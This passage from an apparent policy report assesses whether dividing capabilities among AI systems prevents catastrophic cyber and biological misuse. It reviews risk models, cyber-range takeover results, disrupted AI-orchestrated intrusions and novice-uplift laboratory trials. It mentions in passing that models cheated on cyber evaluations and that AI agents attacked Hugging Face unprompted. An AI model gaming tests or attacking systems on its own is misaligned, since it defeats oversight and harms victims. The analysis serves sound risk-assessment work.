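A critic of separation can just as easily make the opposite mistake, making a harm look likely by listing many routes that are unlikely to succeed and treating them as independent. If twenty independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent.

### A sevenfold discrepancy

Anterola and colleagues ran into the problem in July 2026 with a model of real cyberattacks. They calculate a pathway's expected harm as E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences across ten pathways. Every phase of an attack must succeed (an AND gate), so P is the product of the phases' chances of success, each conditional on the phases before it.

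In one pathway, a capable criminal group takes over a company's network in eight phases, with chances of 1.00, 0.60, 0.50, 0.70, 0.65, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The product is 0.084. Anterola and colleagues use 0.60 instead in their harm calculation, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs. They write that the two figures estimate the same quantity by different routes and differ about sevenfold, and they leave this as an "open modelling question".

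They offer part of an explanation. The phase chances come from a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, whereas the test involved taking over a network, and different phases are hardest in each. But when they varied the two phases hardest in the test, the product only ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out correlation between phases and does not adjust the chances for the attacker's skill. As the mixed group of attackers showed, these omissions can make a product several times too low.

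Other differences seem too small to account for the gap by themselves. The test uses a fixed way into the network, but removing that phase from the product only raises it to 0.14. Ten runs are few, and an exact 95 percent confidence interval for six successes goes from about 0.26 to 0.88, which is still well above 0.084. (An earlier evaluation found three successes in ten, and the interval for that result would include 0.084.)

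The two figures may differ because 0.084 is for criminals attacking a range of real businesses, while 0.60 is for one AI model on one practice network. For the product to reach 0.60, the seven uncertain phases would need an average chance of success of about 0.93, compared with 0.70 now. The AI may be better than the criminals at every phase, or the practice network may be easier to attack than a real one. Anterola and colleagues caution that the test does not directly estimate how often real attacks succeed. Their baseline success rate for this pathway without AI is 0.50. Compared with that baseline, AI improves the attackers' chances by only a fifth, whereas a no-AI rate of 0.084 would imply a sevenfold improvement.

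The test also shows how inaccurate step-by-step guesses can be on a long list. Someone who gave each of the 32 steps a chance of 0.9 would predict success 3 percent of the time. A success rate of 60 percent requires an average of more than 98 percent per step, and few people would guess that high for every step.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 67.9 billion dollars of harm a year. Using 0.084 for the pathways that now have 0.60 would reduce this by less than a quarter, to about 52 billion, because 49.65 billion of the total comes from simpler attacks that less skilled people carry out in large numbers.

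That share is itself a modelling choice, because the authors set the figures for each pathway so that the baseline would add up to the 500 billion dollars a year they assume for global cybercrime. Every dollar figure scales with that uncertain total. They describe their inputs as their own illustrative priors, not estimates from an expert panel, and they leave out any benefit that AI gives to defenders. Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than a billion dollars of harm a year. This harm is summed over many incidents, so it does not show that any single incident would meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

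### Other risk models

The ransomware figures come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in which Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the methodology paper's approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur fraud to state espionage. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They included a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, and they asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the one before it had succeeded. The experts gave estimates for AI systems that can solve increasingly hard benchmark tasks. A more capable AI can therefore raise many factors at once, as in the third row of the table of five steps.

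Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Depending on the scenario, the largest part of the increase came from more attackers, a better chance of success or greater damage per attack. A risk model that included only the chance of completing the steps would have left out much of the added risk.

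The results also show how small errors in individual factors compound when the factors are multiplied. In the espionage scenario, the simulated experts lowered several factors slightly, mostly because they expected AI tools to hinder such skilled attackers, and the total risk fell below the level without AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of this fall is an artefact of how the language models expressed uncertainty. In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

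Some features of the method address the problems described above. Murray and colleagues combine estimates by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, which keeps together the estimates of an expert who thinks every step is easy instead of averaging them with other experts' estimates at each step. They also discuss how finely to divide an attack. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks, but experts may picture different attacks when estimating them, and the list will leave out some real routes. The standard correction for missing routes is a "leak" term, which they set to zero for simplicity. They also don't model the likely increase in attackers when the chance of success rises. Both omissions probably make the estimates too low.

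For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues describe a chain of six stages but give no overall probability, because there are no modern attacks to check one against. They model two stages as OR gates, which an attacker can pass by any one of several routes, since treating such a stage as a single obstacle would understate the risk. They also make the chance of passing each stage depend on the attacker's skill. In this model, even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may hardly change the overall probability while the physical stages remain difficult. They regard this as a temporary reassurance that needs monitoring, because AI design tools and laboratory automation are starting to erode the physical barriers.

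Wisakanto and colleagues avoid precise probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto's group multiplies just three factors: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows from the misuse. The group then places the result in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. A sevenfold disagreement would matter little on such a scale, but the same would be true of most of the improvements a developer might hope to get from separating capabilities.

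All of these calculations require listing the steps in advance. Chin distinguishes linear pathways, such as the release of a weapon, from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact, feed back on one another and spread. For example, a minor disruption can bring down a tightly run supply chain. In non-linear pathways, harm may come from parts that each work as intended, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would greatly underestimate the chance of harm.

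## Cyberattacks: stages, bottlenecks and recorded intrusions

Premise 1 is probably easiest to check for cyberattacks, because security companies have investigated thousands of them and usually describe them in stages. But these descriptions are written to help defenders, and do not necessarily show what an attacker needs.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

A kill chain is a model of an attack as ordered stages, each of which a defender could interrupt. The best-known one for computer networks comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which published it in 2011. It has seven stages:

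1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the means of attack.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: taking advantage of a weakness there.
5. Installation: establishing a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: directing the captured machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, such as stealing data.

According to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), the model gives defenders a common language and helps them choose where to intervene. For example, a company that cannot stop attackers from studying its staff can still try to detect them at a later stage.

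The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers have done in real incidents, sorted into tactics (goals, such as gaining a first foothold) and techniques (methods of reaching those goals). Defenders use it to describe how a given group of attackers works and to check whether their defences cover that group's methods. The version current in early 2026 had 14 tactics. An attacker can pursue several at once, return to one or skip it, so the tactics do not form a fixed sequence.

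The seven stages of the kill chain describe what intruders typically do, but not every attack needs all of them. Someone who only wants to knock a website offline never has to enter the victim's network, and an intruder who already holds a valid password may have little to prepare or install. The chain can still act as an AND gate for a particular attack under way, where breaking one link stops the attack if the attacker has no other way forward.

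The number of stages also depends on who defines them. Lockheed Martin's kill chain has seven stages, the model of a network takeover by Anterola and colleagues has eight phases, and a British test of a similar takeover has 32 steps. ATT&CK lists moving from one machine to another inside a network as a tactic, but the kill chain has no separate stage for it.

Testing whether a stage is necessary requires checking whether attacks that lacked it failed. Incident records are poorly suited to this because they mostly cover attacks that got far enough for somebody to notice.

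### Where the cost is concentrated

Even if no stage is strictly necessary, some may require far more resources than others. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to identify those stages so that they could test whether AI reduces the resources they require.

The study drew on more than 12,000 recorded instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat researchers had collected from over 20 countries. It also used investigators' accounts of past breaches and a public database of major incidents. It covers seven types of attack, selected by how common each type was, how much damage it could do and how much AI could help with it. Because of the last criterion, the seven types are not a representative sample for judging how much AI helps attackers in general.

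The cost figures come from a separate, much smaller exercise. Ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to test them, studied thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 to 2023, including those on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and Ireland's health service in 2021. For each stage of an attack, they estimated the working days and direct expenses a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of the total cost.

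| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |

A tenth is a low threshold for a bottleneck, because if the cost were spread evenly over the seven stages, each would account for about 14 percent and qualify. The stages' shares of the cost are more informative, and the first two make up about 55 percent of the total. Costs varied widely between attacks, though. The last stage cost 525,000 dollars on average, but 16,500 dollars when Rodriguez and colleagues left out a single espionage campaign. In large data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly over the stages.

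On these averages, an AI that did all the weaponization for free would save an attacker a little over a third of the cost. With a fixed budget, the attacker could then afford roughly one and a half times as many attacks. This modest gain fits the view that help with one stage is much less dangerous than help with all of them.

But the calculation only applies to attackers who could already complete every stage. The imagined Google expert always succeeds, given enough days. For someone who can do every stage except weaponization, an AI that supplies that stage could make a complete attack possible, not just reduce its cost. We cannot tell from the cost shares how many such people there are.

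Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges chosen to cover the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It did best at avoiding detection (40 percent) and worst at exploiting weaknesses (about 6 percent). They concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks.

Those scores are now out of date. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's 2026 model before its release, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives average success rates of 100 percent for finding and exploiting weaknesses and 52 percent for avoiding detection. The two sets of tests may not be comparable in difficulty, but exploitation now scores higher than avoiding detection, a reversal in under two years. A developer who relied on AI's weakness at exploitation in 2025 could no longer do so.

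### The 32-step range

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four connected networks. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Folkerts and colleagues described the range in a 2026 paper, and Anterola and colleagues used its results in the model with the sevenfold discrepancy.

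Most of the figures in the table come from Anterola and colleagues and from three reports: UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The result for Claude Opus 5 comes from *It was in the system card*, a blog post that cites Anthropic's own documentation of the model.

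| Model | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | not given | 6 of 10 |
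| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | not given | 8 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a smaller computing budget than the others, and the two figures for GPT-5.5 come from different reports. Ten attempts are also too few to rank models that succeed six, seven or eight times. Still, no model had completed the range before April 2026, and by the summer the best ones did so in more than half of their attempts. UK AISI and CAISI give an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable American models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind them but also completed the range once, and its developer planned to let anyone download it.

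A model that completes 16 steps on average and never finishes cannot take over the network alone. It may still do half the work for a person who can do the rest, so a score of zero takeovers is better evidence about AI acting alone than about AI used by a skilled criminal.

The range is easier than a real network. Each attempt begins with access to the network already granted, so it does not test whether the model could get in. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI concluded from the first successful runs that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself after gaining access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

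Because the range has no defenders, it also cannot measure the consequences of a failed attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one full-length attempt at about 85 dollars for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Twenty attempts would cost about 1,700 dollars, and a modest success rate would be enough if nobody noticed the failures. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent the other nineteen from succeeding.

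AISI said in May 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges. As of 26 October, no post title on its blog had announced results from such a range. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, argues that tests probably now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because AI has become too capable for the simpler settings. It adds that such tests are much more expensive and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, which is another reason to treat the completion rates with caution.

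### Single tasks and whole attacks

The models in the table may have stalled because they could not do a particular step, or because they lost track of a long plan. AISI points out that the number of steps completed is not enough to tell which. The difference matters because, if connecting the steps of an attack is a separate skill, a developer might be able to withhold it and leave the model's other abilities intact.

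Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test of whole attack scenarios, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 percent of the time on single tasks in simulated networks, but only 27 percent of the time on whole scenarios. OpenAI similarly reported that the model could find weaknesses and produce parts of an attack, but could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected systems by itself.

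However, one would expect a large gap between the two scores even if connecting the steps took no skill. A model that completes each step 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, will complete a 21-step scenario about 27 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain this way. It succeeded on all the individual tasks in simulated networks and all those that involved exploiting a weakness, but on only 59 percent of whole scenarios. The scenarios may contain harder steps than the individual tasks, or Astra may have failed some of them by being detected, since its score for avoiding detection was mediocre. If neither explains the gap, Astra still lacks something besides skill at each step.

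Within one generation, models gained much of whatever they had been missing. The success rate on whole scenarios more than doubled from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. A developer whose safety argument depended on a model being unable to carry out a complete attack would have had little time to replace that argument.

The reports on Astra appear to conflict about how far its abilities extend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the Critical rating, which implies that the model can attack well-protected systems by itself. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, none of them in the hardest category, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that the abilities it had observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

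The two may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also relied on its own experts' tests against browsers and operating systems, and a model can find serious flaws in many protected products while failing against the best-protected ones. The difference matters less for premise 1 than it seems to, because a catastrophe requires only one target, or one group of connected targets, that is both valuable and inadequately defended. It need not be the hardest target.

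### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined what attackers ask models to do, whereas tests measure what a model can do when asked. It covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarized each account's activity and matched the findings to ATT&CK, producing 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics.

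Attackers mostly used AI to prepare. About 69 percent of the accounts used it to develop the means of an attack, which is roughly the stage that Google's experts found most expensive. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had a mean risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The figure for the later stages could be low even if AI was good at them. Many attackers never get inside a network, and some of those who do may prefer to work by hand. Anthropic may also have banned accounts before their users got that far.

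In the second six months of the year, observations of people using AI to develop their own means of attack fell by 12 percent, while observations of two activities that usually follow a break-in rose by 8.9 and 6.2 percent. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent.

That rise depends on a score that Anthropic invented, which combines the threat posed by the person or group, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add the three components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, as when someone had built a working attack but had no known victim. They acknowledge that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An increase from 33 to 56 percent therefore does not mean that successful attacks became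 1.7 times as common. Guru and colleagues also say that better detection may account for some of the increase.

The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its models, and Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with enough detail to analyse. It probably underrepresents careful attackers and those who ran a model on their own computers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the public sees the dangers of AI and the company's ability to detect misuse, although it is hard to say which way this would bias the figures.

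The number of techniques an account used AI for did little to distinguish the dangerous accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports a median of 16 techniques per account, with an average of about 16 for the least skilled people and about 20 for the most skilled. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Breadth is no longer a sign of an experienced team, if it ever was, because one general-purpose model supplies it to everyone.

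The group with the highest score, 100, used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable range, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to the software it had built around the model, which allowed the AI to move from one stage of an attack to the next by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so a count of techniques does not include it.

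This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one group, so the evidence for it is thinner than the size of the study suggests. The score also includes the model's contribution to the harm, so an operation in which the AI did most of the work would tend to rank near the top even if it was no more destructive than the rest. The group did break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which would have raised the score for impact as well.

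### From one espionage campaign to many

The group was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a state-sponsored actor. The people running the campaign built the AI system and directed it at a few key moments. The AI carried out the attack, deciding what to do next and which data to collect. Most of the 832 accounts instead used AI more like an assistant, asking it to write code.

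By September 2026 this division of labour had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. The attackers included state services, criminals and a politically motivated individual. Anthropic says each kind of attacker sustained campaigns against several victims, and that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

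One case involves a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to approach to sorting the stolen data. The human operators intervened mostly to adjust the AI's instructions. AI also let the group recover faster after defenders detected it. In Anthropic's view, this reverses an old advantage for defenders, since each detection used to cost the attacker time and money.

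Another case involves suspected members of a criminal network that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one operation, they broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen credential to complete control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. They show that such operations happen, but not how often. Numbers of customers or stolen records are hard to convert into dollars of damage, so they do not show that any of these intrusions would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The attack on the software provider does show how a single incident can grow, because one break-in gave access to many organisations at once.

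These operations fit premise 1 in the sense that the attackers needed many capabilities from AI. A model limited to a single stage would have been much less useful to them. But one company's models supplied all of these capabilities. The attackers brought the intent, the choice of targets and a use for the stolen data, so the gap in the general condition consisted of many capabilities, and a single system filled it.

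### Whether connecting the stages is one more barrier

Any attack with more than one stage requires someone or something to connect the stages, so this ability belongs to every minimal sufficient set for such an attack. Lists of what attackers need rarely included it, probably because people always did it and anyone with the other skills could usually do it too. Now that AI can connect the stages, a developer could treat this as another capability to withhold. If a model only answers questions about one stage at a time, the user has to work out what to do with the answers, and a beginner may not be able to.

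But while skill at reconnaissance makes one stage easier, the ability to connect capabilities affects the whole set. If an AI can tell which capability an attack needs next and obtain it from another system, it matters little that a developer put those capabilities in different places. In the example with letters, once system X can combine its work with Y's, keeping the two apart no longer stops a user who starts with nothing.

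So connecting the stages is a necessary capability, and keeping the others separate protects against attacks only while this one is missing. A developer relying on separation would find it the most important capability to withhold, but recent evidence suggests that doing so for long is difficult. Part of the capability is in the model, as the improvement on whole scenarios between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra indicates. Part is in the surrounding software, which the developer does not control. Anthropic says publicly available programs now reproduce much of what the 2025 espionage group built for itself.

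None of these intrusions directly tested the effect of separating capabilities. The attackers had models that could carry out every stage and connect the stages, so they did not have to assemble an attack from several deliberately limited systems. Having to do so might have slowed them considerably. The cases show that AI now connects the stages of real attacks, but not how well it would do so across systems whose developers were trying to prevent it. People also chose the targets in these campaigns, whereas in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents attacked without being instructed to.

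### What counts of software flaws could reveal

If AI has made so much of an attack easier, we might expect to see the effect in general statistics as well as in reports from AI companies. One obvious statistic is the share of recorded software flaws that attackers exploit, but that share can hold steady even as the danger grows. Suppose AI helped people find so many flaws that the number on record doubled in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, while attackers exploited 1 percent of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would also have doubled, from 500 to 1,000.

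It would be evidence against the most alarming prediction, that AI will soon turn a large share of all known flaws into working attacks. A flaw can be found without being used in an attack. Many of the extra flaws might have been found by people who wanted them fixed, and attackers might have no interest in most of the affected software.

However, if the total doubles and the exploited share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, in this example from 500 to 1,000. If the later stages of an attack were a fixed bottleneck, the extra flaws would go unused and the share would fall. A steady share would mean that exploitation was keeping pace with discovery.

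The statistic is a poor measure of harm. It counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand, and it covers only attacks that depend on a recorded flaw. An intruder who gets in with a stolen password and then has an AI carry out the rest of the attack might add nothing to either number.

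## Biological weapons: past programmes and trials of AI help

An AI system can carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack by itself, because the whole attack takes place on computers. A biological weapon also requires physical work, which a language model can describe but cannot do. Biology is therefore a promising place to look for harms that require several capabilities at once, where no single AI has all of them.

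Biological weapons work involves five broad kinds of capability: planning, acquisition, laboratory work, production and delivery. Planning mostly means finding and using information, so a language model would probably help most there. Acquisition also takes money and contacts, and suppliers can refuse to sell (some companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers ask for). Laboratory work, production and delivery depend on equipment and practice. A person can be good at one of the five and bad at another, so the capabilities are separable in people, though the same may not be true of AI systems.

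### Who had what in three past cases

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had money, land, laboratories, trained scientists and leaders who wanted to kill large numbers of people. It attempted several releases, but none is known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 report by the Center for a New American Security, found problems at several stages. The group apparently never had an organism that would cause serious disease. The material it produced was of poor quality, and it struggled to disperse it. Its rigid hierarchy also made it bad at noticing that its weapons did not work.

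So much went wrong that it is hard to say which failure mattered most. Fixing any one of them would probably not have been enough, as premise 1 implies. But Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, which probably exceeds the casualty threshold in SB 53. The two weapons programmes formed an OR gate, since success in either would have been enough to cause mass casualties, and Aum succeeded in the easier one.

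The Soviet Union had no such gaps. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, it secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. No individual there had all the capabilities the programme needed. Anthropic, citing a former deputy director who defected, writes that Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

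This precedent weakens the case for architectural separation. Soviet officials divided knowledge among researchers to keep the programme secret, but it still produced weapons because managers who knew its purpose combined the researchers' work. AI systems that each handle one harmless-looking part of a project would be in much the same position as those researchers.

In 1979, an accident at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released some of the agent it was making and killed at least 66 people. That is above the death threshold in SB 53, although nobody had tried to deliver a weapon. An accident can therefore cause harm on this scale without the delivery capability that a deliberate attack would need.

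A single person may have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which letters sent to American news organisations and two senators killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from.

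If the FBI was right, a single employee had every capability the attack required, because an ordinary job had provided the training, the materials and the laboratory. That would have left no gap of the kind described in the general condition, so no arrangement of AI systems would have made any difference. The casualties were well below the threshold in SB 53. Some estimates of the total cost exceed a billion dollars, but much of that was spent on cleaning buildings and on precautions, which may not count as damage to property. The letters are therefore not a clear example of one person causing a catastrophe.

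All three cases are compatible with the capabilities all being needed at once. They differ in how easily one person or organisation could bring them together, a difference that people who study these programmes often attribute to tacit knowledge.

### How long the skills take to learn

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn through practice or from a mentor. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes, argues that the need for tacit knowledge is a large part of why such programmes have so often achieved less than their funding would suggest. In her account, a group can have the documents and equipment and still fail for years. Much of the expertise belongs to teams, whose members learn from each other's mistakes, and it is lost when the team breaks up.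 Secrecy also hinders this learning by keeping specialists apart. When Soviet officials moved production of one weapon to a new plant, they had to send experienced staff along with the instructions, and the move still took years.

If this is right, it is reassuring about language models, which learn mainly from written text. An AI could supply a plan that the user lacked the skills to carry out. But that protection would come from a limit on what AI can teach, not from developers dividing capabilities between systems, and it would not stop users who already had the skills.

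SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, published a reply to this line of argument in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use the term for everything from handling a pipette to the intuition of a senior scientist. Treating all of this as one barrier, they argue, makes the barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long a novice would take to learn each kind of skill:

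| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or a different scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest ways of causing harm do not require it. As evidence that people can learn the basic skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part each year in an international competition to engineer living systems.

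Nearly all of those students had teachers, stocked laboratories and colleagues to ask, so the figures are weaker evidence about somebody learning alone and in secret. Ouagrham-Gormley also studied organisations that were trying to make weapons in quantity, while Jia and colleagues are mainly concerned with an inexperienced individual in a laboratory. Even Jia and colleagues expect that learning to change the scale of a procedure takes months or years. Both accounts could be correct, in which case the remaining disagreement is about whether the individual's smaller effort could cause a catastrophe. Evidence about how fast people learn laboratory skills cannot settle that.

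### The Active Site trial

Researchers can measure how much novices can learn without a teacher, and how much AI helps them. In an early pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave employees with no laboratory experience an introductory task, with either an AI model or only the internet to help them (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). The pilot had about ten participants, far too few to support firm conclusions.

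The research non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models.

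The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but no instructions, and their only training was in safety. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group the work came from.

The trial had five tasks, all with low-risk materials. Three of them (cell culture, DNA assembly and production of a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, which stands in for the laboratory work of making a virus from scratch. The table combines Hong and colleagues' figures with those in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial.

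| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, so there is no sign that AI helped novices finish. It may have helped with cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the conventional 5 percent limit for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent with AI and 62.5 percent without it completed cell culture, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

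Other results gave weaker signs that AI helped. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each of 21 steps. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

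The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The experts and skilled forecasters they consulted expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against the large effect many people expected, but weak evidence against a modest one.

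It also covered only part of the pathway. The organisers had already set up the laboratory and acquired the materials. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one working process, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. The tasks did not include large-scale production or delivery. On the other hand, participants had only 20 hours a week for eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined person could take much longer. For these reasons, neither 5.2 nor 6.6 percent is an estimate of a novice's chance of making a weapon.

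Some of the evidence fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual work better from a demonstration than from text. People who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture. But more than half of the internet group mastered cell culture with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, and they think the result challenges that assumption.

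### Why more people finished than the separate rates suggest

Active Site explains the low rate of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of completing each one. This holds only if each chance is the chance given success at the earlier tasks. Multiplying the three rates in the table gives about 2 percent with AI and 1.2 percent without, which is one or two people in the AI group and about one in the internet group. In fact, four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

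The trial's rules explain part of the difference. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the virus production rate already reflects that obstacle, and multiplying by the cell culture rate counts it twice. Leaving out the cell culture rate raises the predictions to 2.8 and 2.2 percent, still only about two people in each group.

Shared skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since someone who is careful and persistent at one task is likely to be careful and persistent at another. Attendance has a similar effect, because anyone who stops coming fails all the remaining tasks, and twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. There were only nine successes in total, so luck may have contributed too.

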